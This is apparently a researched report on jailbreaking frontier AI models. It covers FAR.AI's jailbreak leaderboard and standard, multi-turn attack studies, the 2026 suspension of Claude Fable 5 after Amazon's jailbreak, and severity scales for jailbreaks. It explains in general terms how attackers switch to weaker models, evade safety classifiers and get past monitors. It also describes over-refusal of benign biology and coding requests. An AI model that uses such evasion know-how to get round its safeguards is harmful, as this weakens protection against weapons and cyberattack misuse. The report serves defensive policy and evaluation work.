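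Dollar costs make models easy to compare, but they depend on things other than the safeguards. A company that halved its prices would halve the cost of finding a jailbreak. The estimates leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software and the cost of replacing accounts that an AI company closes.

Gleave thinks such closures do little at present because resellers make new accounts cheap, so he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. A random search on Grok takes about 16 attacks on average. If a company required a $100 deposit and closed each account after ten attacks, the attacker would need two accounts and $200, instead of $58. This would discourage some amateurs but hardly anyone with funding.

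### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a standard with the results. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that leading companies have described publicly and already use.

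If a model fails, its developer could have done better, because competitors' models already resist the attacks that broke it. Passing is necessary for a secure model but not sufficient, because a model that resists the attacks on the list may be vulnerable to others. FAR.AI therefore doesn't certify Fable 5 or Sol as secure.

Grading errors are also unlikely to explain a failure. The graders' false-positive rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6 per cent. At that rate, an attack that never worked would get credit for about five of the 72 requests, far short of the 54 it needed.

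But failing doesn't show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon, because the graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, not whether they were accurate. Some jailbreaks make a model much less capable. In one study by ETH Zurich researchers, a jailbreak reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers at Anthropic more recently found that this loss almost disappears in newer models, and Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't count on this loss.

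The standard measures companies against the best current practice in the industry, not against a tolerable level of risk, so it would be poor if all the leading companies had poor safeguards. Still, to meet it, companies with weaker safeguards would have to match those with stronger ones, whereas the clauses in Google's and OpenAI's frameworks that take account of a rival's weak safeguards push in the opposite direction.

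FAR.AI argues that they could do so without any scientific breakthrough, and recommends several independent layers of defence. If Gleave could have only one, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning before the model answers. In his experience, a model that has accepted a harmful request usually writes about the harm while it reasons. He is more cautious about probes like the one in Anthropic's second-generation filter, because one attack may beat every defence that reads the same internal signals.

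Governments could use the standard to decide which models to buy, or to focus their own testing on the weakest models and domains. They would have to keep it up to date, because companies could train their safeguards against a fixed list of attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the list over time.

### What tests of this kind miss

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each response and adjusts the next attempt. These are often more effective against strong safeguards, but running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Some of FAR.AI's attacks included follow-up messages, but these did not depend on the model's answers, as a real attacker's would. Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

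A study by Cisco, which sells security products, suggests that adaptive attacks could change the ranking as well as the success rates. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks in longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Against GPT-5.4, under 3 per cent of the single prompts succeeded, but nearly 25 per cent of the longer attacks did. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18 to 73 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in longer conversations, at about 8 per cent.

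A model's settings can affect its security as much as which company made it. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* reports that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, reduced the success rate of the longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so people who choose a lower setting may be using a less secure model than the one FAR.AI tested. But Cisco's study wasn't limited to weapons and hacking, so its figures can't be used to correct FAR.AI's.

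Anthropic made a broader criticism of safety tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026, arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For example, a user might ask for help finding a financially secure partner for a widowed relative and only gradually reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, then failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

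FAR.AI's test meets some of Anthropic's recommendations. Most of its requests were newly written, and FAR.AI graded what the answers contained and compared the AI graders' judgements with people's. But it didn't let conversations develop. It also used an OpenAI model to grade every answer, including those from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic warns that AI graders can favour models from the same company. The hand-marked sample contains little sign of this bias. The graders missed five GPT-5.5 answers that people first marked as successful attacks, but a blind second review found that none of the five attacks had succeeded.

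Anthropic also wants tests to count unnecessary refusals. FAR.AI's ranking leaves these out, so a model that refused every request would come top. Fable 5's service blocked all 360 requests when the researchers sent them without a jailbreak, and part of its strength comes from the wide safety margin that Anthropic put around dangerous subjects. When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the service passed him to an older model. Scale AI's *Fortress* test pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a similar harmless one and reports a score for each type. FAR.AI could add a measure like this without changing its attacks.

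Results also go out of date quickly. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, from the security company F5 Labs, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20 in August, the lowest on its leaderboard. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. Grok 4.5's low score fits FAR.AI's result, although F5 uses more general attacks. In a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 came third with 93.31. FAR.AI promised to update its own ranking as companies released new models, and all four companies have since released new models.

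Other tests rank the companies differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to manipulate through instructions hidden in material they were processing. Resisting hidden instructions is different from refusing a user who wants help with a weapon, so a good result there is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with fixed attacks would largely miss.

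### An attacker can choose the weakest model

FAR.AI's main conclusion is that society's protection depends largely on the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for an attacker's purpose, because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another.

Suppose there are four equally useful models. Two would stop an attacker 99 per cent of the time, one 50 per cent and one 20 per cent. If he tries them all and the results are independent, the chance that every model stops him is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10 per cent. Improving the two best models to 99.9 per cent hardly changes this chance, but improving the worst from 20 to 90 per cent raises it to about 44 per cent.

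Some attackers do use several models. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had used chatbots from at least six developers. The group also taught its members to jailbreak them, according to The Cognitive Revolution. This shows that a dangerous group can get access to many models and will make an effort to learn how to use them, though it doesn't show how often someone switches models after a refusal.

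The argument has limits, some of which FAR.AI acknowledges. Each attempt takes time and gives a company a chance to detect the attacker, and some people will give up after the first refusal. The models may also differ in ability. If only one can find the software flaw an attacker needs, its safeguards matter a great deal, however weak the others are. Which model is weakest also depends on the domain. An attacker who wanted help with a chemical weapon could have used Grok or Gemini, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either in biology.

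This means that Anthropic or OpenAI could keep its own promise perfectly without reducing the overall risk much. Each company controls only its own model, and companies disagree about which jailbreaks are urgent. Gleave says one developer told him that a universal jailbreak Gleave's team considered severe was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of result as a top priority. The companies' commitments are also hard to verify from outside, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report.

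The argument is a better reason to bring the weakest companies up to a common standard than to invoke a clause about rivals' weak safeguards. Gleave thinks governments will have to impose that standard. A company could cite FAR.AI's ranking as evidence for invoking such a clause, but the calculation above assumes that the strong models stay strong. If the two best also fell to 20 per cent, the chance that all four would stop the attacker would drop from about 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

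Even that would not cover models whose weights are public. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, and it left these models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. A common standard for closed models would then prevent only the misuse that the best open models could not yet support.

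## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026, had been offline for the second half of June. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards within days of its release, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every user. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but officials treated it as a threat to national security.

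### What Anthropic promised at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, at the same time, but only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

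Anyone who got past the classifiers would therefore reach a model whose full abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous to release openly. In the company's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic said at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test, so the search was still going on at that point.

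Anthropic expected people to find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 eventually, and it did not promise that nobody would jailbreak the model. It aimed to make jailbreaks "either narrow" or "very expensive to produce", and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly through monitoring. To support this monitoring, it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. An attacker can spread a project over many requests that each look harmless, and the company can see the pattern only if it still has the earlier requests.

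### A public claim of a jailbreak

Soon after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had got the model to continue after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the classifiers work separately from the model and were still running. Anthropic added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

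The distinction between refusals and classifiers is reasonable, but Anthropic did the review itself, and outsiders had only screenshots as evidence. The security writer Bruce Schneier did not share Anthropic's view of the model's first days. He called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos and wrote that people had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days (*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026).

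### Amazon's report and the export controls

The finding that alarmed the government came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers gave Fable 5 code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The model identified several of the flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

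Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another reason. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' leading models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

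On Friday afternoon, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Officials said they had already spent hours that day trying to persuade it. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

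US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. This "deemed export" rule applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 pm. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), said it was unprecedented to apply such controls to AI models and access to them.

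### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic says the letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail, and that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. The Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

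David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The guardrails separated the public model from the cyber abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. Sacks argued that a way past those guardrails was almost certain to be serious.

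A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. But a person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to discuss a fix but not to switch off the model over a finding it considered minor.

Anthropic based that view on its finding that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

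Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. It had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, had apparently alarmed officials. Attackers can use such demonstrations as a starting point, but security teams also need them to understand what they have to protect. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack without human help.

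Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, the kind programmers need a model to answer. She also wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and that the colleagues who signed the letter with her had not. Their support is therefore good evidence of how much defenders value such models, but it adds little to her assessment of the finding.

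The comparison with weaker models shows that the answers Amazon obtained would hardly have helped an attacker, but it shows less about what else the technique could have made Fable 5 do. If every model can find the flaws in the test code, the test can't show whether the same requests would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Checking that would require trying the technique on code with much harder flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes all concern the flaws in Amazon's report. Stamos points out that Amazon never claimed to have made Fable 5 search something as large as an entire operating system.

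Amazon did not say publicly how serious it thought its finding was. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Jassy's remark to Bessent about all the leading models suggests that he thought the problem was not limited to Fable 5.

The government had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos in addition to those on a list that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

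According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access with the company. If concern about Chinese access influenced the order, the government may have reacted more strongly than it would have to the same jailbreak in another company's model.

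### The safety margin

Anthropic called the finding minor because of where it fell among the requests that Fable's classifiers block. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, two of which are "dual use", meaning the same work can help attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
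| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system as a security test, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

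The safety margin consists of requests that Anthropic blocks although they are probably harmless. Most are low-risk dual-use requests, and some are benign. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that a jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifiers would not unlock anything dangerous.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and every request scoring 70 or more could do real harm. If the company blocks requests scoring 70 or more, a disguise that lowers scores by 10 points lets through harmful requests that would have scored 70 to 79. If it blocks requests scoring 40 or more, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored 40 to 49, which are probably harmless. An attacker would need a disguise that lowers scores by more than 30 points to get a harmful request through. However, the lower threshold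 also blocks every undisguised request scoring 40 to 69.

This works only if the scores reflect the danger, which is hard to ensure for requests to find software flaws. Anthropic's categories separate flaws that other models can find from flaws they would miss. But a request to examine a program can look the same in both cases, and nobody knows how hard the flaws are to find until someone has found them. The classifier may be able to distinguish the two cases using the model's answer, but it would need information about what other models can find.

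Amazon's technique clearly reached into the safety margin. Whether it could have gone further depends on whether it would also have worked on harder flaws.

### Did the finding break the promise?

Anthropic had promised that a jailbreak would either be narrow or require great resources. Moussouris describes ordinary requests followed by several manual steps that a competent programmer could easily carry out. This jailbreak therefore did not require great resources, so Anthropic kept its promise only if the technique was narrow.

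The technique was narrow in that it unlocked one kind of task, but it could still be useful against many programs. Anthropic had not set a measure of narrowness at launch. It has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that includes a score for breadth.

The promise about monitoring is harder to assess, because Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak and Anthropic hasn't reported whether its own monitors had detected anything. A miss wouldn't necessarily mean the monitoring had failed, since the monitors are meant to catch attackers, and a trusted partner testing code with known flaws may not look like one. The 30 days of stored data should at least have let Anthropic search for other people using the technique.

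On the public evidence, the finding probably did not break the promise. Amazon's researchers got routine help available from many other models, and nobody has shown that they could have got more. But the promise was loose enough that only a much worse jailbreak would clearly have broken it.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, writing that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models after BIS reviewed the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available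 again on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the safeguards now block the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more.

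Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the harm to defenders, since debugging is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses. The 99 per cent figure suggests that she was too pessimistic about the fix, but it applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Peng and colleagues found in experiments that retraining a filter works less well against altered versions of an attack, and Anthropic gave no result for altered versions.

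The repair may also have done little to stop users from finding the flaws described in Amazon's report. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's tests. A user might therefore get much the same answer. The repair improves security mainly if the technique could have led Fable 5 to flaws that are harder to find, a possibility that Anthropic's comparison left open.

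Nearly all the figures in this case come from Anthropic, including the 99 per cent and the results for weaker models. The main outside check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This general judgement, which the public has only in Anthropic's words, doesn't confirm either the 99 per cent figure or the results for weaker models. But if Anthropic reports it accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly even of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department restricted it.

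### A narrower filter for biology

Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity while working to reduce the one for biology. At launch, Fable's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, including many about everyday health. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose such broad blocking to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's assessments had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a skilled attacker can make such work look like ordinary research.

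On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that it had retrained with more detailed rules about harmless uses, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. The change mainly benefits doctors, nurses and people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers can't use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development without special access.

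Allowing more requests narrows the margin between what the classifier allows and what could do harm. In the example with danger scores, if the threshold rose from 40 to 60, an attacker would need to lower a score by just over 10 points instead of 30. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones and still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. That improvement could make up for the smaller margin, but Anthropic gives no figure for how well the new classifier resists jailbreaks compared with the old one.

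### What standard the order implied

The government never published a test that Fable 5 had failed, so outsiders can only infer its standard from what officials did and said.

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at one point insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No deployed model is known to meet that standard, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its models do. The standard is even harder to meet for a model with many users. If a model has 200 million users and one in a million finds a minor way around its safeguards, 200 people will have found one. Under this standard, OpenAI could not have released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it in every round of testing. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

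An administration official described a more limited rule to Axios, under which any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government first. The official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable. This rule is easier to defend, because the harm a jailbreak can do depends on the abilities that the safeguards restrict. It also answers part of Stamos's objection that officials had singled out one company for a weakness that every model shares. But a model that is better at hacking is no easier to protect from jailbreaks, so if the rule still required safeguards that nobody could bypass, it would keep the most capable models off the market.

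Sacks's account implies a standard that companies could meet, which is to fix a known jailbreak or withdraw the model until they have. The difficulty is the time allowed, since Anthropic had 90 minutes and the fastest repair system described earlier, which Sangfor uses for its filter, takes 16 hours. Fable 5 was subject to export controls for 18 days, although negotiations and testing took up part of that time. If each report of a minor jailbreak took a model offline for three days, two reports a month would make it unavailable a fifth of the time. At 18 days per report, it would be permanently unavailable. The open letter to the administration asked for "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026).

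The government required less to lift the controls than officials had reportedly demanded at first. Anthropic blocked one reported technique, CAISI tested the safeguards, and the company agreed to work more closely with officials. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 had become impossible to jailbreak. Other leading developers could probably meet such conditions, but they would have to negotiate them case by case. Lutnick described the process as working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

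Even people who want the government to have such powers objected to this. Anthropic says the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export limits on AI models may be justified, told CyberScoop that decisions like this need clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

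The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky" ground, partly because Congress had not written the export laws for models that people use over the internet. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, BIS has said that potential access to controlled technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it, yet Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and not any particular output.

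A strict standard could also make jailbreaks harder to find. If a jailbreak report can take a product off the market within a day, companies have less reason to invite outside testers or to tell the government what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials. Companies might also remove abilities that cyber defenders use, according to experts in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

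### Anthropic's commitments to the government

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. It will give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research. And it will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary common standard.

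Some of this continues earlier work, since the government had helped red-team Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic also said it would join the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the June executive order set up, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It is creating a team to watch its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

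Early testing of the safeguards is probably the most useful of these commitments, because officials could find a weakness, or decide they can tolerate it, before millions of people depend on the model. The promise to notify officials of jailbreaks would have helped less in June, because it covers only "significant" ones and Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor.

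## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about "significant" jailbreaks, but it spent much of June 2026 disagreeing with officials about whether one jailbreak was significant. To respond in proportion to a jailbreak's severity, a company needs a way to measure it, and outsiders will trust the response only if they accept that measure. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum published another in November. Both rate only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

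### The precedent in software security

Software companies have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades. It gives each security flaw a score from 0 to 10, so that the company that wrote the software, its customers and regulators can compare flaws in the same terms. Security teams need this because they usually don't have time to repair every flaw.

AI companies are now in the same position, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. It cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. But many of the remaining jailbreaks may do little harm, and a company that treats them all as emergencies will be slower to fix the few that matter.

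Anthropic wants a shared scale so that developers can sort new findings, release highly capable models more safely, and describe risks consistently to governments and business partners. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing.

For years, the US government relied mainly on CVSS scores to decide how quickly its agencies had to repair flaws, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced the score-driven deadlines with a decision procedure that takes more context into account.

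### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
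| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large saving of an expert's time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
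| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, which has a maximum score of 4, concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

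The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level, from CJS-0 for a total of zero to CJS-4 for the highest totals (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the finding is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is. For example, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials.

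Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. Suppose each extra point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. A jailbreak that scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 is then 3³ × 3² × 3¹ × 3⁰ = 3⁶, or 729, times as dangerous as one that scores 0 on every axis. But such a sum can't represent a factor of zero. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new adds no danger even if everyone knows it, so Anthropic needs a separate rule for that case.

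Assessors may raise the initial level if they think the scoring understates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level: a single output is dangerous enough on its own to require a response, the company cannot fix the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with another open finding.

### The Forum's version

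In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also has four scores. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and the combined rating runs from low to critical. The table follows the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

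| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of task, such as finding flaws and writing malware |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by people with a lot of knowledge | A novice can use it with little effort to run an automated task |
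| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware points out that the two schemes are strikingly similar. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but no one has confirmed that it helped write the framework. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had also worked on Anthropic's draft.

The Forum gives capability gain more weight. In a plain sum, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other factors gets 10 points, while one that scores 3 for capability gain and 3, 2 and 1 on the others gets 9. A well-known trick that barely helps an attacker would rank above a less known one that unlocks nearly everything the model can do. Anthropic's stopping rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the gain is zero. In the Forum's framework, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other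 scores, which presumably means that a small gain limits how high the rating can go and a large gain limits how low it can fall.

The meaning of the top score for capability gain has also changed. Anthropic's top score describes what an expert could do with the output, whereas the Forum's compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. If a jailbreak fully unlocks a model that is only slightly better than public tools, it could get a 3 from the Forum, based on the wording that Tom's Hardware reports, but would probably get a low score from Anthropic.

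Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though somebody else might find it independently. The Forum's score depends on what it takes to find the technique, so a reporter's silence probably wouldn't lower it.

The Forum also says that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard security ratings. Developers and researchers have until 21 December 2026 to comment on the framework, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

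### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the importance of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model that month and getting it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a severe rating.

If someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

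The 2021 case also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. If the technique could be used to find only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth. If the person who discovered the technique kept it secret, it would also score zero for discoverability. Its total could be fairly modest, although the flaw put computers around the world at risk. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this situation, and the example given is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

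### Amazon's finding on the scale

The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts. Amazon's researchers had got the model to find flaws in test code and, once, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do all of this. The table shows how the finding would score on the Forum's scale, first on Anthropic's account and then assuming the technique would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that other models miss. All the scores are illustrative, and neither organisation has published its own.

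| Score | Anthropic's account | Assuming real uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
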